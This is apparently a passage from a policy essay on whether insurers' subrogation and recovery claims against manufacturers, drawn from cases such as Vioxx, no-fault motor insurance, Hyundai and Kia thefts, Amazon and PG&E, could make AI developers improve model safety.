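Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, can recover only from the part of a settlement that represents medical costs. In the leading case, *Ahlborn*, Arkansas had paid about $216,000 to treat a woman injured in a car crash. She settled for $550,000, roughly a sixth of her full loss, and the Supreme Court decided in 2006 that the state could recover only a sixth of its claim, about $36,000. An employer's health plan that moves too slowly can lose everything, because the Court held in 2016 that such a plan generally can't collect from a member's other assets once the member has spent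 the settlement on things like food and travel.

These limits help explain the very low recovery rate the Department of Labor reported for health insurers. That rate covers every kind of accident, so drug companies presumably account for a small share of the recoveries.

#### Vioxx

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 after a clinical trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Tens of thousands of patients made claims. Merck won most of the cases that went to trial, and in November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle the rest.

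The settlement did not require each patient to prove that Vioxx had caused their injury. To qualify, patients had to have had a heart attack or a certain kind of stroke, received at least 30 pills, and taken the drug within about two weeks of the injury. An administrator then awarded points based on how long they had taken Vioxx and on other risks such as age and smoking. By mid-2010 the programme had paid $4.35 billion to 32,886 people, an average of about $132,000. Germany's €120 million limit, divided among that many people, would come to about €3,600 each.

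Health insurers had paid for much of the treatment and wanted a share of the money. In 2008 a group of them asked a federal court to hold back payments until the administrator identified which claimants were their members. The court refused, and an appeals court upheld the decision. Many private insurers later joined a programme that paid them part of what they claimed, and Medicare and Medicaid made separate arrangements.

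Merck had already agreed to pay the $4.85 billion when this dispute began. The liens determined how the money was split between insurers and patients but did not change the amount Merck paid. If insurers had relied on liens and no patients had sued, Merck would have paid the insurers nothing.

### Why courts reject direct claims

A health insurer could avoid thousands of individual cases by suing the manufacturer for its own losses, claiming the total it had spent on treating everyone the drug injured. American courts have often rejected such claims because the insurer's loss is too remote, meaning that it lost money only because somebody else was injured.

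A Massachusetts court applied the rule in 1846, in *Anthony v. Slaid*. A man had contracted to support a town's paupers for a fixed price, and the court wouldn't let him recover the extra costs he incurred when the defendant's wife assaulted one of them. In *Holmes v. SIPC* (1992), a securities case, the Supreme Court gave three reasons for the rule: it is hard to work out how much of an indirect loss the defendant caused, courts would need complicated rules to stop different claimants from recovering the same money, and the people directly injured can sue for themselves. The states that sued tobacco companies in the 1990s faced the same objection.

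The third reason is weak when injured people can't prove their cases individually. In the trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx, patients on the drug had heart attacks, strokes and similar events at 1.92 times the rate of patients on a placebo. This implies that Vioxx caused about 48% of those events among its users (0.92 ÷ 1.92). Courts usually ask whether a drug more likely than not caused the plaintiff's injury, so if they relied only on this trial, every patient would lose. If the rate were slightly more than twice the placebo rate, every patient could win, and Merck would pay for about twice the harm it had caused.

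An insurer with 1,000 of these patients could estimate that Vioxx had caused about 480 of the injuries, without knowing which ones. Letting the insurer recover 48% of its total costs would give the manufacturer roughly the right incentive. The remoteness rule often prevents this, and subrogation doesn't solve the problem because each claim the insurer takes over is as weak as the patient's own.

Insurers have done better when they sue to recover what they spent on the drug itself. In *Desiano v. Warner-Lambert* (2003), a federal appeals court let health insurers sue over the diabetes drug Rezulin because they alleged that the company's deception had led them to overpay for it. That loss didn't depend on any patient being injured. In 2009, Merck paid $80 million to settle similar claims from insurers and other payers over Vioxx, less than 2% of what it had agreed to pay patients.

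### Which of these problems AI shares

Car crashes are typically separate events with immediate damage and a fairly obvious cause. In drug claims, the harm can appear later, the cause is often harder to establish, and many claims can arise from the same product, which a regulator has approved. AI losses share some features with both.

- **Statistical causation.** When an agent deletes a database, its logs should show which command did the damage, even if they don't settle whether the model was at fault. A model that gives slightly worse medical advice than its rivals is much more like Vioxx. Its developer could cause many injuries without anyone being able to prove a single one.
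- **Delay.** Lost data and mistaken purchases usually come to light quickly. Security flaws in AI-written code may go unnoticed for years.
- **Many similar claims.** This is where AI models most resemble drugs, since one fault can affect thousands of customers. But those customers' claims may have less in common than those of patients who took the same pill.
- **Regulatory approval.** General-purpose models don't generally need the kind of approval that a new drug does. This removes one obstacle to recovery, because approval often protects manufacturers. Supreme Court decisions in 2011 and 2013 blocked most claims against makers of generic drugs, which fill about 90% of American prescriptions. Michigan tried to recover what it had spent on Vioxx, but its own law then protected makers of federally approved drugs, and a state appeals court held in 2011 that this protection applied to the state's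 claim too.

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) questions whether governments should use public money to underwrite private AI risks when AI, unlike vaccination, doesn't clearly provide a public good. The US vaccine fund partly avoids this objection by taxing vaccines. The design of that tax matters because it is the only payment most manufacturers make towards the injuries.

### What a levy rewards

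The American vaccine tax has little connection to how often people receive compensation for each vaccine. The following figures use the current tax rate and HRSA's counts of doses distributed and successful petitions from 2006 to 2024.

| Vaccine | Tax per dose | Successful petitions per million doses | Tax collected per successful petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | $0.75 | 3.1 | $246,000 |
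| Tetanus, diphtheria and pertussis booster (Tdap) | $2.25 | 2.6 | $882,000 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | $2.25 | 1.2 | $2.0 million |
| Five-in-one childhood vaccine (DTaP-IPV-HIB) | $3.75 | 0.2 | $18 million |

Successful petitions measure harm only roughly, because most end in settlements and the programme doesn't weight them by severity here. Many of the flu petitions are for shoulder injuries caused by giving the injection in the wrong place. Manufacturers and their customers pay for those injuries through the tax, although the person giving the injection made the mistake. An AI fund that paid for every loss involving a model would similarly charge developers for deployers' errors.

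The tax used to vary more with risk. According to Relias Media's *Vaccine Prices Should Drop*, it was once $4.56 for any vaccine that included pertussis, $4.44 for measles, mumps and rubella, 29 cents for polio and 6 cents for diphtheria or tetanus alone. But every manufacturer of a pertussis vaccine paid the same rate, even though the newer acellular version causes fewer reactions than the older whole-cell one. Congress replaced these rates with the flat 75 cents in 1997.

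Suppose two companies each sell 10 million doses of the same vaccine. Company A's version injures 10 people and company B's injures 30, and each injury costs $375,000. A tax of 75 cents per dose raises $15 million, exactly enough to compensate everyone injured. Each company pays $7.5 million, although A's vaccine caused $3.75 million of harm and B's caused $11.25 million. If B spends money to halve its injuries, its tax bill doesn't change.

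A levy that adjusts to match total claims gives a slightly stronger incentive for safety. B's improvement would cut the cost of injuries by about $5.6 million, and its levy would fall by half of that. But A's levy would fall by the same amount, so B would gain no advantage over its competitor. In general, a company under such a levy bears a share of injury costs equal to its market share. Sweden's sales-based premiums work roughly this way, so a company with 5% of sales bears about 5% of the cost. A few large AI developers would each bear a larger share, but a safer developer would still pay the same rate as its rivals.

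The levy has to depend on each company's own record to reward the safer company. HRSA's public figures wouldn't be enough to set such a levy, because the agency combines manufacturers' dose counts for each type of vaccine to keep each company's data confidential.

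## Statistical studies of whether liability improves safety

Claims records from motor, workplace and medicines insurance show how much insurers recover, but not whether products became safer as a result. No study seems to isolate the effect of subrogation on product safety. Most of the research is on the broader question of whether people and companies take more care when they expect to pay more for the harm they cause. The AI proposal depends on this effect, because subrogation is just one way of making a developer pay.

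### Why the effect of subrogation is hard to measure

Differences between state subrogation laws look like a natural experiment. MWL Law's *Anti-Subrogation States Split On Impact Of Latest FEHBA Preemption Regulations* (2016) describes Missouri and Arizona as well known for prohibiting subrogation by health insurers, and Garretson Group, which deals with insurers' claims on injury settlements, adds Connecticut and Kansas. If subrogation makes manufacturers more careful, a researcher might hope to find more product injuries in these states than elsewhere.

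But manufacturers sell the same products in every state. The four states with bans have about 6% of the US population, so even if their laws stopped every recovery by a health insurer, a company with customers spread evenly across the country would save only about 6% of what it pays such insurers. Any change it made to its product would also reach customers in all 50 states, so a comparison between states would not show it. The sums are also small, according to Department of Labor figures. Federal law also lets many employers' health plans ignore the bans. Courts disagreed for years about whether plans for federal employees could do the same, until the Supreme Court decided in 2017 that they could.

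*The Impact of Tort Reform on Employer-Sponsored Health Insurance Premiums* used data on health plans covering more than 10 million Americans a year between 1998 and 2006, and found that replacing the collateral source rule with an offset reduced premiums by 1% to 2%. The savings were mostly in plans that control doctors' spending loosely, which suggests that doctors cut back on tests they had been ordering to protect themselves from lawsuits. This finding about medical costs doesn't show whether anything became safer.

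*Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* comes closer, comparing death rates from non-motor accidents across states and years. States that weakened the collateral source rule had more deaths afterwards, as supporters of subrogation would predict. But states that limited product liability had fewer deaths, even though that reform also reduced what wrongdoers paid. This may be because lower liability costs make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, so people buy more of them. States often passed several reforms at about the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate, so neither result is strong evidence by itself.

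### No-fault laws and road deaths

Economists have studied motor insurance much more thoroughly. Sixteen US states adopted no-fault laws between 1971 and 1976. Under these laws, a driver's own insurer pays for injuries up to some threshold, and the injured person can sue the other driver only if the injury is more serious. This resembles the AI proposal with most of the recovery step removed. If making the responsible party pay improves safety, these laws should have led to more dangerous driving.

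In 1982, Elisabeth Landes published the first major test of whether no-fault car insurance, which restricts lawsuits over accidents, increases road deaths. She used fatal accident rates in all 50 states from 1967 to 1976. Cato Institute's *The Faults of No-Fault* summarises her argument. If insurance covered every loss, insurers could charge careless drivers higher premiums, which might replace the incentive that lawsuits had provided. But insurers don't pay for pain and suffering under no-fault, so careless drivers no longer pay for it either. Landes therefore expected deaths to rise most in states that barred the most lawsuits. She found this pattern, with little effect in states like New Jersey, where an injured person could sue once medical bills reached $200.

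She also found a smaller effect where a few insurers dominated the market. She reasoned that insurers in such markets can cooperate more easily to charge careless drivers for the costs they impose on the industry. If she is right, insurers can supply some of the missing incentive without recovery claims, provided they know who is careless.

Zador and Lund repeated Landes's analysis in 1986 with more years of data and found the opposite effect, according to *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003). In *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents*, Loughran (2001) used data from 1967 to 1989 to compare the change in death rates in the 16 states with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. He found no evidence that no-fault increased fatal accidents, and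 no link between no-fault and measures of careless driving.

Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, found that traffic deaths rose under no-fault. States might have adopted no-fault because they already had many accidents, which would make the law look dangerous even if it had no effect, so they modelled which states were likely to adopt it and adjusted for this.

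The conclusion by Cummins and his colleagues that no-fault made the roads more dangerous depends heavily on their adjustments for other differences between states. Before those adjustments, the fatal accident rate between 1982 and 1994 was about 15% lower in no-fault states than in the others, according to figures Knowledge at Wharton gives from an earlier version of the study. The adjustments accounted for more speeding, more drinking, more travel on dangerous rural roads and poorer emergency services in the states without no-fault, among other differences.

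Nearly all the states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time, so earlier studies couldn't separate the effects of the two changes on driving. Using data from 1970 to 1998, Cohen and Dehejia compared no-fault states only with states that had compulsory insurance but still allowed lawsuits. They also found that recent changes in deaths didn't predict which states would adopt no-fault.

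Some Canadian provinces have restricted lawsuits more than any US state. In Quebec and Manitoba, people injured in a crash can't sue, however serious their injuries. Ghazal (2008), in *Three Essays on Insurance*, compared four provinces that had adopted some form of no-fault with three that hadn't. Fatal accidents rose by 6.3% in Quebec and Manitoba and by 4.1% in Saskatchewan, which had a weaker version of the law. They did not change significantly in Ontario, where people with severe injuries could still sue.

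| Study | Data | Estimated effect of no-fault on road deaths or fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Landes | US, 1967–76 | 4% increase with a $500 threshold, over 10% with a $1,500 threshold |
| Loughran | US, 1967–89 | No detectable increase |
| Cummins and colleagues | US, 1968–94 | 7% to 14% increase, depending on the method |
| Cohen and Dehejia | US, 1970–98 | 6% increase |
| Ghazal | Canada, about 30 years | 5% increase overall |

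#### Why the studies disagree

The main difficulty is that only 16 states changed their laws, all within about six years. During those years the price of petrol jumped and the federal government imposed a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit, which probably saved more lives in some states than in others. A study's result can therefore depend on which states it compares and how it controls for other changes. When Cohen and Dehejia used only the four years around each change in the law, their estimate shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

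Many years of data only partly solve this problem. A state's death rate usually changes slowly, so 20 annual figures contain much less information than 20 independent observations would. Economists didn't routinely correct for this until the mid-2000s, so some older studies may have understated the uncertainty in their results. Loughran detected no effect, but an increase of about 5% would be easy to miss with so few states.

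The studies also measure no-fault in different ways. Some treat every no-fault state alike, although a $200 threshold barred few lawsuits and a $2,000 threshold barred many. Cummins and his colleagues got their 13% to 14% estimates by comparing states with and without no-fault. Ghazal reports that the estimate fell to about 7% when they instead used the share of claims that the law barred.

An increase in deaths of around 5% seems more likely than no increase, especially since Landes and Ghazal both found larger effects under stricter laws. But any increase is odd, because no-fault mainly stops lawsuits over minor injuries, and a victim's family can generally still sue over a death. The laws could cause more deaths only if drivers who worry less about small claims become more careless in general.

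#### Whether insurance makes drivers careless

Cohen and Dehejia also examined moral hazard among drivers who bought insurance only because the law required it. They estimate that compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, and that each one-point reduction increased road deaths by about 2%. This matters for AI because a developer that faces recovery claims will probably want liability insurance against them.

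The estimate looks too large. It implies that when 1% of drivers become insured, total deaths rise by 2%. If those drivers had previously caused an average share of deaths, they would have to cause three times as many once insured. Uninsured drivers are probably riskier than average, but even if they started at three times the average rate, that rate would have to rise by two-thirds. The direct effect of compulsory insurance on deaths also changed sign between versions of the analysis. Cohen and Dehejia suggest this is because drivers who stayed uninsured, now illegally, became more careful.

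*On the Road Again*, using data from 1982 to 2006, similarly finds that states that required drivers to buy more cover had higher death rates. Both results fit Shavell's point that insurance weakens the incentive to take care when the insurer can't see how careful its customer is. A motor insurer knows little about how someone drives, but an insurer covering one of a few large AI developers could afford to monitor its customer much more closely.

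### Employers and workplace deaths

Employers are more like AI developers than drivers are. They are businesses, they can change how a dangerous process works, and a large employer's workers' compensation premiums depend partly on its own claims. Viscusi and Moore estimate that workplace death rates would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation. Their estimate is therefore some of the most encouraging evidence that companies respond to the cost of injuries.

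They looked at deaths, which can't be exaggerated, because records of lesser injuries can be misleading. More generous benefits give workers more reason to report a sore back or stay off work longer, so reported injuries can rise even while employers are making their workplaces safer. Several studies in the 1980s found that reported injuries increased with benefits, but that doesn't necessarily mean workers' compensation makes workplaces more dangerous.

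Some caution about the 20% figure is still warranted. Every US state had a workers' compensation system, so Viscusi and Moore could not compare states with and without one. They had to extrapolate from the effects of higher and lower benefits to what would happen with none, and the relationship might not hold that far. States with generous benefits may also differ in other ways, such as how strictly they inspect factories. The incentive should also be weak for small employers, because their premiums mostly reflect the average record of their industry.

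Even if the estimate is right, it measures the effect of premiums that employers pay regardless of fault, not of recovery claims. The workplace evidence therefore supports charging developers according to their safety records more directly than it supports subrogation.

### Aircraft makers

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 offers an apparent test of whether liability makes manufacturers' products safer, because it exempted makers of small planes from product liability claims once a plane was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this age limit to estimate the effect of liability on accidents. In a summary on his blog, Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok reported that the end of manufacturers' liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6% (*Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, 2013).

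Manufacturers had built the planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them, so the improvement must have come from owners and pilots. Helland and Tabarrok argue that product liability reduces the cost of an accident to the owner, who then invests less in safety. Once owners could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer, they became more careful.

The aircraft result supports De Chiara and his colleagues' worry that making AI developers liable could make deployers careless. But the study's design deliberately leaves out the benefit that the AI proposal is meant to produce, a better product. The result applies most closely to a model that anyone can download and run, because its developer can't fix the copies already in use, whereas a developer that runs its model on its own servers can change it at any time.

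*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) studies the earlier period when liability for small planes was expanding. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. The paper concludes that the increase reduced sales of new planes by 90%, so pilots kept flying old ones. It estimates that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which have more accidents.

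Liability probably didn't cause the whole collapse in sales, since the early 1980s also had a recession and very high interest rates. Still, the study identifies a way for liability to make people less safe even if it makes each new product safer. If recovery claims made the best AI models more expensive, some businesses might keep using older models or switch to cheaper ones whose developers were harder to sue. The effect would probably be weaker than it was for planes, because a plane can fly for 50 years, whereas businesses often replace an AI model within a year or two, and better models have often become cheaper.

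Neither study shows whether the threat of liability led manufacturers to design better planes. To find out, researchers would need to compare planes designed under different liability rules while accounting for other changes in engineering and regulation.

### Drugs and new products

Studies of drug liability cannot easily separate what manufacturers do from what doctors do. A drug company sells the same pill nationwide, but a doctor usually practises in one state. If that state makes drug companies liable for more harm, the doctor may react much more than the company does.

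An injured patient can often sue both the doctor and the manufacturer, so a law that moves more of the cost to the manufacturer can also reduce the pressure on the doctor to be careful. The doctor might then prescribe the drug more freely or monitor patients less closely. Injuries and prescriptions could therefore both rise after such a law even if the drug's safety had not changed.

Model developers and deployers have a similar relationship. A developer sells one model to customers in many states and countries, while a deployer's risk depends largely on the law where it operates. A recovery right in one small state might therefore change how local businesses use AI before it changes the model.

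In a 1993 study, Viscusi and Moore examined American manufacturers' investment in new products. They found that low to moderate liability costs encouraged research and development, but very high costs discouraged it. For the average company in their data, liability costs raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were trying to avoid lawsuits over bad designs.

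This is some of the better evidence that manufacturers themselves respond to liability. But a company can spend more on research without making its products safer, and may even introduce products with new dangers. Companies in industries with high liability costs may also do more research for other reasons, such as the complexity of their products.

The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* raises the further problem that courts find new products harder to judge than familiar ones. A new product may cause less harm overall, but in an unfamiliar way. If courts are harsher on unfamiliar harms, liability can discourage products that would have improved safety. For example, an AI system that prevents many of a human bookkeeper's mistakes might occasionally delete a whole ledger. Insurers would have a recovery claim for the deletion, but nobody would pay the developer for the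 mistakes the system prevented.

### The argument over whether product liability is worth its cost

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, conclude that the case for product liability is weak for many widely sold products. They accept that liability can lead companies to improve safety, but argue that it may add little when safety regulations and the risk of losing sales over a dangerous product already put strong pressure on companies. They cite studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine in which the growth of liability had no clear effect on safety.

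They consider two other benefits. Liability raises the price of dangerous products, which may lead consumers to buy fewer of them. It also compensates victims, though many already have insurance. They weigh these benefits against the system's high legal costs and the chance that liability will make useful products too expensive.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply that this evidence is far too limited to justify giving up product liability. Studies of three products can't show that liability does nothing for the safety of thousands of others, and failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there isn't one. They are also less confident that markets and regulators can keep products safe, because consumers often can't see a danger and regulators may lack the information or resources to act on it. They add that, besides reducing accidents, product liability is also meant to let injured people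 hold a company to account for wronging them.

That last argument gives little support to subrogation, because an insurer that recovers its money after the victim has received payment isn't an injured person seeking justice. The case for letting it recover rests mostly on deterrence and on keeping premiums down, so Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about deterrence matter more here than in ordinary lawsuits.

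However, their reasons for doubt seem weaker for AI than for cars or household goods. Businesses that buy a model often can't tell how frequently it will make a serious mistake in their use, whereas car buyers can look up crash-test ratings. General-purpose models also don't usually need a regulator's approval. And market pressure protects bystanders poorly, because a developer may lose few customers when its model harms someone who never chose to use it. Market pressure should work best when customers suffer the losses themselves and can trace them to the model, as when a coding agent deletes a database.

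### From drivers and manufacturers to AI developers

The no-fault studies suggest that liability may affect safety much less than the earlier numerical example assumed. In that example, reducing a developer's cost share from 100% to 30% more than triples the remaining harm. According to figures in Knowledge at Wharton, no-fault laws barred about 70% of crash victims from suing, yet road deaths rose by only about 6%. The comparison is loose because the barred claims were mostly small, so the laws removed much less than 70% of the cost to careless drivers. But a gap this large is a reason to distrust the more optimistic figures.

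An effect as small as the 6% in the motor studies could justify a system of recovery only if claims were cheap. With a 30% cost share, harm had to fall by about 23% to break even when recovering a dollar cost another dollar. If recovering a dollar cost 11 cents, as it does for motor insurers' collision claims, the break-even fall would be about 3%. Neither figure includes what the developer spends on precautions, and the second also leaves out its cost of defending claims.

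Developers may respond more strongly to liability than drivers do. A driver already risks injury by being careless, so the threat of a lawsuit adds only a little to the incentive to be safe. A developer's staff aren't in danger when its model deletes a customer's records. The developer also has engineers who can study many failures at once. Viscusi and Moore's larger estimate for employers also suggests that developers may respond more strongly.

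Most of these studies also have a different starting point, because they measure what happened when an established system of liability became somewhat stronger or weaker, while claims against AI developers are only beginning. The first increase in liability may prompt cheap precautions of the kind that drivers and aircraft makers had already taken. But a developer that already tests its models thoroughly, to protect its reputation or avoid regulation, may have few cheap precautions left.

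Settling the matter with similar studies of AI will be difficult. Loughran could compare 16 states with the rest of the country, but the few large AI developers sell much the same models everywhere. If a law made them liable and losses then fell, the cause might be the law or the next generation of models. More detailed evidence might help, such as whether a developer fixed the faults that led to claims sooner than similar faults that didn't, or whether it improved its models most in the uses where it had to pay. Researchers would need incident records and details of model changes, which developers and insurers mostly keep private.

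## Lawsuits by insurers and other payers against manufacturers

Economists haven't managed to measure the effect of subrogation, but a few lawsuits show how companies behaved while insurers or governments tried to recover very large sums from them. The order of events matters in each case, because if a company fixed its product before the payers sued, the money they later won can't have caused the fix, though fear of a lawsuit might have.

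### Hyundai and Kia

Hyundai and Kia made 14.3 million cars between 2011 and 2022 that allegedly lacked basic anti-theft devices, mainly engine immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without its own key. Videos on social media showed how to start these cars with a screwdriver and a USB cable, and thefts surged across the United States. The carmakers fitted immobilisers as standard to the same models in Canada, according to Santiago (2026), in *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents*.

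Insurers say they paid out more than $1 billion for stolen and damaged cars, and about 200 of them are trying to get it back. They accuse the carmakers of negligence, fraud, breach of warranty and violating consumer protection laws. The carmakers asked a federal judge in California, James Selna, to dismiss the case. They argued that the insurers had collected premiums to bear the risk of theft, and that the insurers needed to give specific facts about each policyholder.

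Selna rejected both arguments in November 2023. He also considered the economic loss rule, which bars most negligence and product claims for purely financial loss. The rule could have barred claims for the stolen cars, because damage to the defective product itself usually counts as financial loss. But according to Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Can't Escape Insurers' Claims Over Theft-Prone Cars* (2023), he accepted that leaving out an anti-theft device can also lead to injuries and damage to other property. An insurer might struggle to make the same argument about an AI agent that only deletes data.

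Nearly three years after that ruling, the insurers were still trying to recover their money. One insurer's claims against Hyundai's American subsidiary were set for trial in May 2026 as a test case, according to Law360's *In Re* page on the litigation. Selna had dismissed the Korean parent companies in 2024 for lack of jurisdiction. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in September 2026, partly because most of the cars had entered the country through Californian ports, but it left one part of the jurisdiction question for Selna to decide. AI developers based in the United States couldn't delay an American insurer in this way, but foreign ones might.

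The carmakers didn't wait for the insurers' case to end before changing their cars:

- **November 2021.** Hyundai began fitting immobilisers to all its new cars for the American market.
- **February 2023.** Both companies started offering free anti-theft software for existing cars. By that November, dealers had installed Hyundai's on more than 1 million vehicles, Insurance Journal reported.
- **December 2025.** The companies settled with a group of state attorneys general, who considered the software inadequate. They agreed to offer a free hardware repair that they estimated could cost over $500 million, according to Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025). The repair puts a zinc sleeve around the ignition, as Dura (2025), in *Hyundai and Kia on the hook for $500 million-plus*, reports. The deal also requires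 immobilisers or equivalent technology on future cars.

The states deserve most of the credit for the hardware repair. It is harder to say who deserves credit for the software, because by early 2023 the companies also faced bad publicity, lawsuits from owners and pressure from cities. They later reached a settlement with owners that included the software and up to $145 million in payments. The federal safety regulator did much less, and concluded that the missing immobilisers weren't a safety defect.

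Insurers may have contributed by refusing to sell coverage. State Farm and Progressive stopped writing new policies for some of the affected models in certain cities in January 2023, a few weeks before the software came out. Insurify's *Judge Rejects Hyundai, Kia's Efforts for Quick Lawsuit Dismissal* described difficulty getting insurance as a new obstacle for owners. Refusing coverage can hurt the manufacturer within weeks, whereas a recovery claim can take years.

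The claim is still large enough to matter to a carmaker planning its next model. Spread over 14.3 million cars, $1 billion is about $70 per car. A company that expected to repay all of it would save money by fitting any device that prevented the thefts for less than $70 per car, even without counting other lawsuits.

Other plaintiffs have had mixed results in suits over the same defect. Selna's court decided in June 2025 that Ohio's product liability law barred negligence claims by five Ohio cities. The same month, the Ninth Circuit (2025) asked New York's highest court whether the carmakers owed a duty of care to cities there. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which filed a brief in the New York case, now lists it as settled.

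### Amazon

Many products on Amazon come from outside vendors, often in China. When one of these products burns down a house in the United States, the homeowner's insurer may be unable to find the vendor or bring it to court. Several insurers therefore sued Amazon. American states generally make the seller of a defective product strictly liable, so most of these cases depended on whether Amazon was a seller. Amazon had advertised the products, taken payment and often stored and shipped them, but had never owned them.

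Erie Insurance paid about $313,000 after a headlamp allegedly started a house fire, then sued Amazon for negligence, breach of warranty and strict liability. A federal appeals court ruled for Amazon in May 2019 because Amazon had never held title to the headlamp. Two months later, a judge in Wisconsin decided that Amazon could be strictly liable for a flood that State Farm had paid for and blamed on a faulty bath tap adapter. The judge reasoned that Amazon was closely involved in the sale and the manufacturer was out of reach. State Farm lost another case against Amazon in 2020, over hoverboard fires in Arizona.

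Injured customers who sued for themselves got equally inconsistent results. A California appeals court held in 2020 that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that burned a customer, while the Texas Supreme Court ruled for Amazon in 2021 after a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control.

In August 2021 Amazon announced that it would pay valid claims of up to $1,000 for injury or property damage from products sold by outside vendors, without charging vendors that had followed its rules. It also tightened its requirement for larger vendors to carry liability insurance. These changes made it easier for victims and their insurers to collect money, and gave the vendors' insurers a reason to ask what the vendors were selling.

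The insurers' lawsuits may have helped bring about the new policy, but either of two other events could also explain it. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission had sued Amazon only a month earlier to make it take responsibility for recalling hazardous products, and the California ruling had increased Amazon's potential liability in its largest state market.

The insurers chose to sue Amazon because they could find it and it could pay. Insurers' claims over AI might likewise reach only the cloud company or software marketplace that resells a foreign developer's model. The reseller could press the developer to improve the model, but only if the reseller had enough bargaining power.

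### Pacific Gas and Electric

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, made the largest subrogation payment of any company discussed here, though it isn't a manufacturer. Its power lines started many of the destructive fires in northern California in 2017 and 2018, including the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. Insurers paid for the burnt homes and businesses, and PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

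The insurers had an unusually strong legal claim. Under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, California courts make utilities pay for property damage caused by their equipment, even if they weren't careless. State fire investigators had also traced most of the fires to PG&E's lines. So the insurers didn't have to prove what PG&E should have done differently and had little need to pay for their own investigation of each fire.

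In September 2019 PG&E agreed to settle the insurers' claims, worth roughly $20 billion, for $11 billion. It paid this in full, in cash, into a trust for the holders of those claims when it left bankruptcy in July 2020. Some insurers had already sold their claims to hedge funds at a steep discount, so not all of the money reached insurers. Such sales give insurers money sooner without reducing what the defendant pays.

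PG&E also promised $13.5 billion to uninsured and underinsured victims and $1 billion to local governments. Insurers' claims made up about 43% of the $25.5 billion total.

PG&E later spent billions of dollars trimming trees, burying power lines and strengthening equipment. It also adjusted its lines to cut power within a tenth of a second of a fault. The company reported that ignitions on those lines in high-risk areas fell 68% in 2022 compared with its recent average. In 2021, though, its equipment started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres.

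The prospect of another bankruptcy must have made PG&E take fire safety more seriously, but state and federal authorities were also pressing it to do so. A 2018 state law expanded the annual wildfire safety plans that utilities had to produce. Another law, in July 2019, set up a fund to help utilities pay for future fires and gave those with a safety certificate better access to it. PG&E was also on criminal probation over a fatal gas explosion in 2010, and the federal judge overseeing the probation repeatedly pressed it to clear trees from its lines. Customers pay for most of the safety work through their bills, with the regulator's approval, so PG&E had less reason to resist it than a company that had to pay for its own precautions.

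The 2019 law also gave utilities a reason to offer insurers no more than 40% of the value of their subrogation claims, because the new fund's administrator must generally approve settlements at or below that level. PG&E's 2019 settlement was worth about 55%. Subrogation had become expensive enough for legislators to limit it, and legislators could respond similarly if insurers began to recover billions of dollars from AI developers.

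### Tobacco

In the 1990s, American states sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers through Medicaid. Ordinary subrogation would have been nearly useless because each smoker's claim was hard to prove and juries tended to think that smokers had accepted the risk. Most states therefore sued for their own losses, using theories such as fraud, conspiracy and breach of consumer protection laws.

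A few states also changed the rules of proof. In 1994, Florida amended its Medicaid recovery law to let the state use statistics to show how much illness smoking had caused, and to stop companies from defending themselves by blaming the smokers. Florida's Supreme Court upheld most of the law in 1996 but required the state to identify the patients. Florida settled the following year. British Columbia passed a similar law in 2000, and other Canadian provinces copied it. In 2025, a court approved a C$32.5 billion settlement of claims by the provinces and smokers.

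Four American states settled separately with tobacco companies in 1997 and 1998 for about $40 billion. The other 46 signed a joint settlement in November 1998 that was expected to bring them $206 billion over 25 years. No court had decided whether most of the states' legal theories were sound. Private health insurers and union health funds also sued over the harm from smoking, but federal appeals courts mostly rejected their claims as too remote. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, which had sued alongside its state, was an exception and received $469 million. So the states' success depended partly on powers that an insurer doesn't have.

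The settlement banned billboards and cartoon characters, and the leading companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack when it was signed. Higher prices improved health by leading people to smoke less, but the settlement didn't make cigarettes safer. The companies' payments depend on how many cigarettes they sell, so the payments, like the vaccine tax, don't reward a company for making a less harmful product.

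### Blackbaud

Software suppliers usually have contracts with their customers, and these can help or hurt an insurer that sues the supplier. When hackers attacked Blackbaud in 2020, four insurers covered 97 of the schools and charities that stored data with it. Travelers paid its policyholders more than $1.5 million and Philadelphia Indemnity paid more than $600,000, according to Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Rescues Cyber Insurers' Subrogation Claims* (2026). The combined payments average about $22,000 per customer, too little to justify a separate lawsuit for each.

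The insurers sued in December 2022 for negligence and breach of contract. The contract claim mattered more because the economic loss rule doesn't apply to contract claims. Travelers argued in its appeal brief that Blackbaud had promised to maintain commercially reasonable security and had not done so. Travelers also said that Blackbaud itself had advised customers to spend the money on investigating and responding to the breach.

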